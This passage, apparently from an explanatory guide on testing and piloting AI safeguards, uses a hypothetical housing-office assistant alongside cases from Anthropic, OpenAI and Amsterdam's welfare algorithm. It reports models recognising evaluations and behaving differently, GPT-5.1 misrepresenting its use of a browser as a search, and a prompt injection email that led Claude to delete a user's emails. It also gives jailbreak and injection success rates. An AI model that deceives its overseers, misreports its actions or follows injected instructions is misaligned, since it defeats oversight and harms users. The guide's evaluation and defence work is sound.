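| Final system: probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

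Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large drop in added compute, to roughly 1% of what the model itself needs.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks from the rates. At the rate of the 2025-style system, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses, and the attackers found one. If both systems were equally strong and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in seven. But the attempts weren't independent, since the same people made many of them. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payments between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did,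 with considerable effort and automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system in a month-long silent trial on live traffic, and describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the 2025-style system in the newer comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about a third, so the new design alone does not account for the 87%. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one, but all of these rates are low, so the final system may well be the best compromise.

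The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to give such tests a common structure. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents five principles as steps. The developer defines what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies why the evidence and the plan are enough. The first step is the easiest to skip, but whether a success rate of 4.4% is low enough, even when it is down from 86%, depends on a requirement the developer should have set beforehand. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument from test results to a conclusion about whether a system is safe enough.

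### Mitigations that depend on people

If a mitigation relies on staff to review answers or on users to read warnings, the test has to include them. The conditions should also resemble ordinary work. With 1,800 transferred questions a week and five caseworkers, each answers 72 a day. A caseworker who answers ten questions on a quiet afternoon, knowing that somebody will check the answers, will probably do better than the same person at question 60 on a busy Monday. The office can give caseworkers a full day's queue of past questions and mix in some whose correct answers it already knows, without telling them which.

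Other offices have staff approve the assistant's drafts instead of writing their own replies. To test this review, an office can plant wrong drafts among the correct ones and count how many the staff catch. It should also compare the replies that go out with those of staff who work without drafts. A test with many planted errors is likely to make the review look better than it is. If half of the drafts are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious of all of them, but at a real error rate of 2%, they would see 49 good drafts for every bad one and might stop reading closely.

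Tests with people also need more data, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. For example, a caseworker who misunderstands a rule may get every question about it wrong. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 to 1. If five caseworkers write 460 replies each and ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is about 5.6, so their 2,300 replies carry as much information as about 410 independent ones. If 46 caseworkers wrote 50 replies each, the 2,300 replies would be equivalent to over 1,500 independent ones. Testing more people therefore helps much more than giving a few people more questions, but this is difficult for an office that can spare only five caseworkers.

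The banner needs a different experiment, because it is supposed to change what tenants do. The office could recruit volunteers, give each of them an invented case and a wrong answer from the assistant, and show the banner to a randomly chosen half. It would then count how many open the official rules before deciding whether to apply. Because the cases are invented, no one loses a real benefit. If 10% open the rules without the banner and 35% with it, a little over 40 volunteers per group are enough to detect the difference. If the banner raises the share only to 15%, the office needs about 680 per group. Volunteers may read more carefully than a worried tenant on a phone, so the banner's real effect is probably no larger than the measured one.

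Asking people whether they would notice a warning cannot replace such an experiment, because it measures their opinion of the banner rather than the number of tenants who check, which is the figure needed for the register.

### When the model recognises the test

Another weakness of testing a language model is that the model may recognise the test and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

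A model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched could pass every test and still cause harm in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined a stage in the training of OpenAI's model o3 that was meant only to improve capabilities and included no tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). When o3 was given such tests, the share of samples in which it wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% at the start of this stage to 20.6% by the end. Earlier work had shown that such awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

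How much this objection matters depends on the harm. If the assistant overlooks an exception for sons in full-time education, it will most likely overlook it in a test too, because the error comes from missing knowledge. The objection is much more serious for behaviour that a model can change when it recognises a test, such as claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. Artificial questions can give misleading results even when the model doesn't recognise the test, because staff who invent questions tend to write complete sentences and name the benefit correctly, which many tenants don't.

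### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's approach is to build the test from real use. Its researchers described the idea in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and developed it into a method called Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts, which the researchers check after the release by applying the same graders to real traffic. They did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3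 million conversations with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

Models rarely seem to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. This is good evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model, but it can't rule out that a model sometimes suspects a test without saying so.

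#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the housing office's forecast of 0.74% were off by this factor, the true rate could be about 0.5% or 1.1%, which are on either side of the pass mark.

Deployment Simulation was better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink than OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

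The formal comparison was less favourable. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After improving the simulation, they registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They expected the forecasts to beat a simple baseline, which assumed that each problem would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Neither set beat it by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts beat estimates based on the difficult prompts, but the March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not do so significantly. Williams and colleagues explain that the baseline was hard to beat because many rates barely changed between the two models. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation came closer than the baseline in 8 of 11 cases.

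#### Calculator hacking

The method's main success was finding a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated audit found it, even though nobody had written a test for it and a list of known harms would not have included it. But the audit ran only in hindsight, and finding one fairly common misbehaviour is little evidence of how many others the audit would find. Developers still need to search live traffic for new problems after release.

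Calculator hacking was also the method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users asked. The team thinks better engineering can fix much of this.

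#### Limits of the method

Tests on sampled conversations are likely to miss very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a million. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

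The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, and it uses questions from past conversations. People will ask a more capable model for other things. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for them. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, which would become less useful if models learned to hide their intentions.

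Replaying is harder still for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. They then had a third model try to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model worked without these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

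An organisation without ChatGPT's traffic can still use the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results still correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave better. The housing office is better placed than an outsider because it has its own tenants' questions.

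OpenAI used this method to compare models, but it can also test a mitigation. The office would replay the same past conversations with and without the transfer. Faults in the simulation would affect both runs, so the difference between their rates should be more reliable than either rate alone. The replay can't show how tenants would react to being told that a caseworker will answer tomorrow, because past conversations contain no replies to that message. Some tenants may give up or ask a general chatbot instead, and the office would need a live trial to learn how many.

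## Piloting a mitigation in real use

A pilot shows how a mitigation copes with ordinary working weeks, including full queues, sick leave and impatient tenants.

Suppose the housing office switches on the transfer for one branch, whose tenants ask 1,000 of the city's 10,000 weekly questions. The software passes 150 of them, or 15%, to caseworkers, and each takes six minutes because the caseworker has to open the tenant's file first. At that rate, caseworkers across the city would get 1,500 questions a week and spend 150 hours on them, which is the work of about four full-time caseworkers.

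The pilot's 150 hours match the total in the register, but the register's total was based on 1,800 questions at five minutes each. If only 1,500 questions reach the caseworkers, the software is finding at most 75% of the 2,000 eligibility questions, not 90%. The formula then predicts 95 harmful errors a week, just inside the pass mark of 100. If 100 of the 1,500 transfers are mistakes, it predicts 102, and the mitigation fails. The office would miss this shortfall if it recorded only the hours.

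Four caseworkers are also enough only on average. If 30% of the week's questions arrive on Monday, answering them takes 45 hours, but the four caseworkers have only 30 hours between them that day. They don't clear the backlog until Friday evening, and only if nobody is ill or on leave.

People also adapt to a mitigation. A tenant who has waited a day for an answer to "Do I qualify?" may ask "What is the income limit?" next time. The software doesn't recognise this as a question about eligibility, so the assistant answers it at once. A caseworker with a full queue may paste questions into a general chatbot and forward its answers without checking them. The questions also change, for example when new benefit rates start in January.

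Anthropic saw this kind of adaptation in Claude Code, its programming agent, which used to ask for the user's permission at each step. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But a short test with new volunteers would be unlikely to have shown the decline in attention.

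### Choosing a design

| Design | In the housing office | What it can detect | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The assistant and the transfer run on live questions, but tenants see only the staff's replies | Errors on current questions, missing data, slow or broken software | Almost nobody |
| Limited group | A few hundred tenants use the system for real | Workload, workarounds, confusing messages, common faults | The group |
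| Staged release | One branch, then four, then the whole city | Full queues and rarer harms | Mostly tenants of the first branches |
| Randomised comparison | A lottery decides who gets the transfer | The size of the mitigation's effect | Whoever draws the worse version, which nobody can name in advance |
| Introduction site by site | Branches switch in random order until all have the transfer | The effect, separated from changes that reach every branch | Early branches if the transfer does damage, late ones if it helps |

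A silent trial suits a new system whose mistakes would be hard to undo. It takes a lot of staff time, because caseworkers must still answer every question themselves, and it cannot show how tenants react. The office should also commit beforehand to correcting a caseworker's reply when it is wrong and the hidden draft is right, even though the trial is then no longer quite silent.

A pilot with a limited group is the quickest way to find out whether the work is manageable, but it will miss most rare harms. If the system harms one tenant in 1,000, a pilot with 300 tenants has only a 26% chance of including at least one such case. With 3,000 tenants the chance is 95%, which is the main argument for releasing in stages. But a staged release has no comparison group of its own. If the first branch starts in spring and the next four in autumn, the office can't tell whether a new problem comes from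 the larger scale or the time of year.

A randomised comparison measures the effect best, and medical researchers have shown that it is feasible with AI. Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 such trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and 70 reported a positive main result. That share may be high partly because researchers publish failures less often. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, recommends comparing clinicians with and without the tool on changed decisions, time spent, extra investigations and errors with consequences. The housing office needs a similar range of measures, because a transfer that halves the errors but doubles everyone else's waiting time may not be worthwhile.

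That last effect can also spoil the experiment. If the office randomises individual tenants, caseworkers busy with transferred questions will answer the telephone more slowly for the comparison group too. Randomising whole branches with separate staff avoids this, but makes the result less precise, because the office is then comparing a handful of branches rather than thousands of tenants.

An office that plans to give every branch the transfer can choose the order at random. Suppose harmful errors fall from 2% to 1% in the branches that have switched, and from 2% to 1.5% in those still waiting, because the city has simplified a form in the meantime. The transfer then accounts for half a percentage point of the drop, while a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full percentage point to it.

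### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have the most experience with silent trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted at admission how long each child in the heart services would stay. The trial ran for the first six months of 2024 and covered 1,052 admissions. The team stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and compared them with the actual stays. If clinicians had seen a prediction of three days, they might have planned to discharge the child on day three, making the prediction come true.

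A silent trial can also help a team adjust a system before anyone relies on it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial that hid the AI's findings from radiologists. The team reviewed the findings afterwards and used the results to choose settings and prepare a safety case for the health service.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what such a trial should check, including whether the necessary data arrive, how long predictions take, how well the model performs for different groups, and how often it receives data from patients it was not built for. The developers should not change the model during the trial. Later studies, in which clinicians can see the model's output, should examine whether they trust it too much or override it when it is right.

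*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found huge variation in methods and measures, and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The review covered 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, many of which neglected how people would work with the tool, according to a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. Tikhomirov told MedBound Times that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful" and others did the bare minimum. So a claim that a system passed a silent trial means little until the developer says what the trial measured and what result would have counted as a failure.

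### What to settle before the start

Before the first tenant uses the transfer, the office should write down how long the pilot will last, what it will measure, and what would make the office stop or expand it. Here is one possible plan.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Duration | 12 weeks, including January, then 8 weeks of following up tenants' claims |
| Comparison | A similar branch without the transfer |
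| Measures | Harmful errors in a blind sample, waiting times, minutes per reply, tenants who give up, telephone calls |
| Stop at once if | A tenant loses a benefit that the office cannot restore, or fewer than 80% of transferred questions get a reply within one working day for two weeks running |
| Expand if | At week 20, harmful errors are at most 1% and 95% of replies have met the one-day limit |
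| Otherwise | The pilot ends and the branch returns to its old procedure |
| Consent | Tenants see a notice before they start, can leave at any time, and can use a telephone line that is no slower |
| Authority | The service manager can stop the pilot alone but needs the director's agreement to expand it |

The follow-up is there because the damage appears late. If the city takes eight weeks to decide on a claim, a tenant who gets bad advice in week 12 may not find out until week 20.

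One serious case can justify stopping the pilot, but the office should expand it only at the planned date, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Suppose there were no real difference between the two branches. If the office compared them every week for ten weeks at the usual 5% significance level, and ended the pilot at the first significant difference, it would wrongly report a difference about 19% of the time.

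Tenants can't meaningfully consent to using the assistant if their only alternative is 40 minutes on hold. Consent also matters in a silent trial, where nobody acts on the output, because the system still processes people's data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore calls for an ethics board to review even silent trials in US hospitals, and treats checks for bias between groups as a core requirement.

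### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documents of Smart Check, the algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, then designed its own tests. The city ran them on the personal data and returned only totals. Lighthouse could not check individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

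Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found wrongdoing.

#### The mitigations

The developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and left out gender, nationality, age and stand-ins for them such as postal codes. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide, as the city set out in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The city also trained staff not to trust the algorithm too readily.

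The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022, the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### Results before the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse reports that this share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as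 those with a Western one.

Which group appears worse off depends on the measure. Among applicants the model flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, so the Dutch were worse off by that measure. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, a model generally can't satisfy both definitions of fairness at once, so the city was right to pick one and give its reasons.

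It also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past applications from Western nationals that had deserved investigation and to those from non-Western nationals that had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and faulty applications. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown.

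#### Results in live use

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (the sources give different months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often | Caseworkers | First model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The biases had reversed. The model also flagged more applicants than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was hardly better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse thinks it flagged too many because the threshold was set too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in ordinary work. A higher threshold could have prevented the excess flags, but it might not have fixed the reversed bias,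 which Lighthouse found harder to explain.

Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, close to the rates before the pilot. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men. A model that treated both alike would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. The pilot raised serious doubt about the model's fairness but was probably too small to establish whether the model was fair.

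The city's final evaluation was milder than the journalists' verdict. According to a summary on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, it concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's figures, and the design of the pilot makes it hard to check. Lighthouse reports that the model completely replaced the old screening, so there was nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. Both accounts may be true if employees checked the applications the model flagged but nobody screened the full set independently, which is roughly the procedure described in the city's register. If the city had left a random quarter of applications to the old process, it could have compared the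 two methods directly.

#### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that the algorithm not discriminate, and the team could not show that it met this requirement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine and test the model. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city, had already recommended stopping because he thought the benefits were too uncertain to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024.

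The decision seems right, since any harm from another year of testing would have fallen on applicants and the burden of proof was on the city. But it sent Amsterdam back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called it "a bit like no decision". By the city's estimate, the project had cost roughly half a million euros, including the years of development before the pilot. One of its more useful results was a measurement of the caseworkers' bias, which nobody had tried to correct systematically.

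### Anthropic's browser agent

Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is an agent that reads web pages, clicks, and fills in forms on a user's behalf. Its main danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

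Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot of a browser agent with 1,000 paying users in August 2025. Before the pilot, Anthropic tried 123 attacks from 29 scenarios on the agent in autonomous mode, in which it acts mostly without asking. The new mitigations reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero. For the pilot, Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites and some other categories of site, and looked for testers whose work was neither safety-critical nor sensitive. It reasonably justified the pilot on the grounds that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make.

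The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product was wise without complete protection. The figure comes from deliberate attacks on an agent acting alone, so an ordinary user's risk was much lower, especially if the agent asked before taking risky actions. But Willison's objection is fair for anyone whose inbox an attacker might target. Keeping the group small limited how many people could be harmed, but it didn't make the harm to each person less severe.

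| Date | Who could use it | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 users of the Max plan | 123 attacks | 23.6% without the new mitigations, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max users | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | About 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 5: 3.8% without safeguards, 0% with them. Fable 5: 0.3% with them |

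At the second step, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described the remaining 1% as a meaningful risk. A later Anthropic help page put the rate for Opus 4.8 below 0.08%. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported that the general release followed in August 2026.

The rates in the table do not show a single trend, because Anthropic changed the test each time. By 2026 the newest models resisted every attack in the original test even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports how the older Opus 4.5 did on the new test. Attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. A configuration that had scored about 1% on one test thus did very badly on another, where its safeguards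 barely reduced the success rate. The latest 0% results therefore cover only the attacks people know about now.

Those zeros also come from a limited number of tests. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

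The pilot probably improved the defences, since Anthropic says that it learns of new attacks partly from monitoring real use and trains its models on them. It is less clear what happened to the pilot's users, because all the success rates come from staged attacks and the announcement of the general release does not give the number of users who met a real one. In the released product, unlike the original pilot, Claude by default approves actions that a classifier rates as safe and consistent with the user's request, instead of waiting for the user each time. This may well be safer, given how readily people click "approve", but the early months of the pilot are little evidence for it.

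### Testing under a regulator's supervision

Some regulators supervise pilots. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market or into service. The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. Where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until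 December 2027.

Article 60 covers systems like Smart Check, which helps decide who gets welfare, but its conditions on reversibility and consent would fit such a system badly. A city can reverse a refusal, but it can't undo a home visit. Applicants with something wrong in their paperwork also have the most reason to decline to take part, so the city would learn little from the pilot about the people the algorithm is meant to find. Consent is still worth requiring when an investigation can hurt people, but the city would have to rely more on silent trials for its accuracy figures.

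The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing. It helps firms work out how to test and monitor AI systems that they are ready to use with real customers, while the firms remain responsible for following the rules. A first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in late 2025, and the regulator planned to start a second in April 2026. An outsider would still need to see what each firm measured, because taking part does not certify that a system is safe.

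### How pilots mislead

Pilots most often give false reassurance because they rely on volunteers. Tenants who sign up for a new online service tend to be at ease with online services. Suppose that such tenants make up a fifth of the city's tenants, and that one in ten of them gives up when the assistant promises an answer tomorrow, compared with three in ten of the rest. A forecast based on the pilot would be 150 abandoned questions a week out of 1,500, but the full release would result in 390. Anthropic's pilot had a similar gap by design, because it turned away the users with the most sensitive work.

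Extra attention has much the same effect. The pilot branch gets the keenest caseworkers, a project manager who visits every morning, and help from head office when the queue fills up. The other branches won't have any of this. The office can withdraw the extra help for the last four weeks of the pilot and see whether the results hold. This costs almost nothing, but project teams seldom want to do it.

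The choice of branch can also make the mitigation look more effective than it is. If the office picks the branch with the most complaints last month, complaints there will probably fall even without the mitigation, since an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The office should compare it with a branch that had an equally bad month, or decide by lottery which of the two branches gets the mitigation.

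A pilot without a stopping rule is harder to correct, because the team can treat every disappointing result as a reason to continue. The team always expects to have a plausible fix in a few weeks, and more tenants rely on the service each month. Delay can also be convenient, because US federal agencies have to report on testing and monitoring only for high-impact systems that they have fully deployed. A system that stays a "pilot" for three years can therefore affect thousands of people without the agency having to report on either.

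## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release

Suppose the housing office has tested the whole transfer and found 23 harmful errors in 2,300 replies, a rate of 1%, which is exactly the pass mark. At 10,000 questions a week, that rate would still produce about 100 wrong answers, each of which could lead a tenant to lose a benefit. Whether that is good enough depends on how reliable the figure is, how often the telephone desk makes mistakes, and how much of the damage the office can undo.

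### From an error rate to a verdict

With a sample of that size, the residual risk is between 60 and 150 harmful errors a week. The office can't tell from a pass mark of "at most 1%" which number in that range to use. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, it would have to find no more than 14 errors in 2,300 replies. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.74%, the register's forecast, would fail that test about seven times in ten. If the office instead accepts up to 23 errors, an assistant with a true rate of 1.2% will pass more than one time in five.

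The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to add a safety margin to their limits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the margin should allow for flaws in the assessment, later changes in the system, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. They found that developers often leave the margin out.

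The office can also ask whether tenants would be better off without the assistant. European transport regulation has a similar rule that a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Suppose the telephone desk would receive the same 10,000 questions and can repair half of its errors, for example by backdating a claim. The table shows how many tenants a week would suffer lasting harm.

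| Telephone error rate | Telephone desk | Assistant, if the office repairs 80% of errors | Assistant, if it repairs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150 | 20 | 100 |
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.3% | 15 | 20 | 100 |

The assistant is better even without repairs if the desk misinforms 3% of callers, and worse with or without them if the desk misinforms 0.3%. At 1%, the office's own figure, whether the assistant is better depends on repairs. The office can backdate an allowance but can't restore a lost right to appeal, so it should count errors that lose tenants that right separately. The assistant's replies are in writing, so the office can search them for tenants who got the same wrong answer. To find out whether repairing 80% of errors is realistic, staff could try to repair 20 known errors from the pilot.

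The telephone desk's error rate is uncertain too. If the office found 5 errors in 500 recorded calls, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, which covers most of the table. The assistant may also get more questions than the desk would. If 4,000 of the 10,000 come from tenants who would never have phoned, and both services have an error rate of 1%, the desk would mislead 60 people a week and the assistant 100. Some of the other 40 may be no worse off, because without the assistant they would have guessed wrong or not applied at all, but the office has to ask such tenants to find out.

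The 1% is also an average, so the rate could be higher for some tenants. For example, the average would still be about 1% if tenants who write in a second language asked 15% of the questions and got harmful answers 3% of the time, while everyone else got them 0.65% of the time.

Comparing a system with its previous version is risky because the baseline changes with each update. If an office dismisses a 10% rise in errors as noise at every update, its error rate will have nearly doubled after seven updates. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar danger across the AI industry, where the total risk can grow unnoticed as developers compare their models with human performance, their own earlier models or competitors' models.

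Even when the limit is met, there may be reason to reduce the risk further. Safety engineers often require that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are low enough to accept. An organisation must keep reducing the risks in between until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve. By the register's forecast, adding the banner would spare another 14 tenants a week at almost no cost, so an office that follows ALARP would add it even if the transfer had already met the pass mark.

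### Who may refuse

In US aviation, the regulator limits how often catastrophic failures may occur, and manufacturers have to meet that limit. The housing office sets its own limit, so it needs someone who can enforce that limit on the people who want to launch.

One arrangement lets the director decide on release but gives the head of the complaints team the right to refuse it, because she will deal with the consequences of wrong answers and won't be judged by the launch date. The director can overrule her only in writing, with reasons. If she doesn't respond, that counts as a refusal, so that a release can't be approved just because her team was too busy to reply.

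The same right should cover internal use, such as caseworkers consulting the assistant before tenants can. AI companies often run their most advanced systems internally first, but Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about public releases.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many safety-critical industries use safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted versions for some of their models' risks. The argument starts with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. The office could claim that the assistant with the transfer will cause at most 100 harmful errors a week on the city's website over the next six months. It would then divide this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

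Suppose the office had skipped the full test and checked only the software.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software passes on at least 90% of eligibility questions | A test on a month of questions that the developers had not seen | Questions may change when new benefit rates start in January |
| Caseworkers get at most 2.4% of their replies wrong | Their manager's opinion | Nobody has measured it with a full queue |
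| Other questions cause at most 40 harmful errors a week | A blind check of a random sample | The benefit rules may change |
| Staff would notice if any of this stopped being true | A monitoring plan | Nobody has tried it |

The second claim, about caseworkers' accuracy, undermines the whole case. The expected total is 74 errors a week if caseworkers are as accurate as the register assumes, but 146 if they get 5% of their replies wrong. Better evidence about the software can't make up for this, because at that rate there would still be 140 errors even if the software recognized every eligibility question. A cautious reviewer could assume that the untested caseworkers are wrong as often as the assistant, which is 8% of the time on eligibility questions, and that would bring the total back to 200.

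An untested banner would do less damage to the case for release. If the office can show that errors stay below 100 without the banner, it can keep the banner on the page without relying on it in the argument. For each mitigation, the reviewer should therefore check whether the conclusion still holds if that mitigation has no effect.

Critics doubt that safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers developed them for mature technical systems, and Ziosi and colleagues report the objection that they lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out harms that nobody has thought of, and a well-organised document may make readers too confident. Dropping safety cases would be a poor remedy, though, because an office that releases a system without one relies on the same assumptions without writing them down.

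Test results that show no failures are particularly easy to overstate in an argument for release. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Safeguards that fail together

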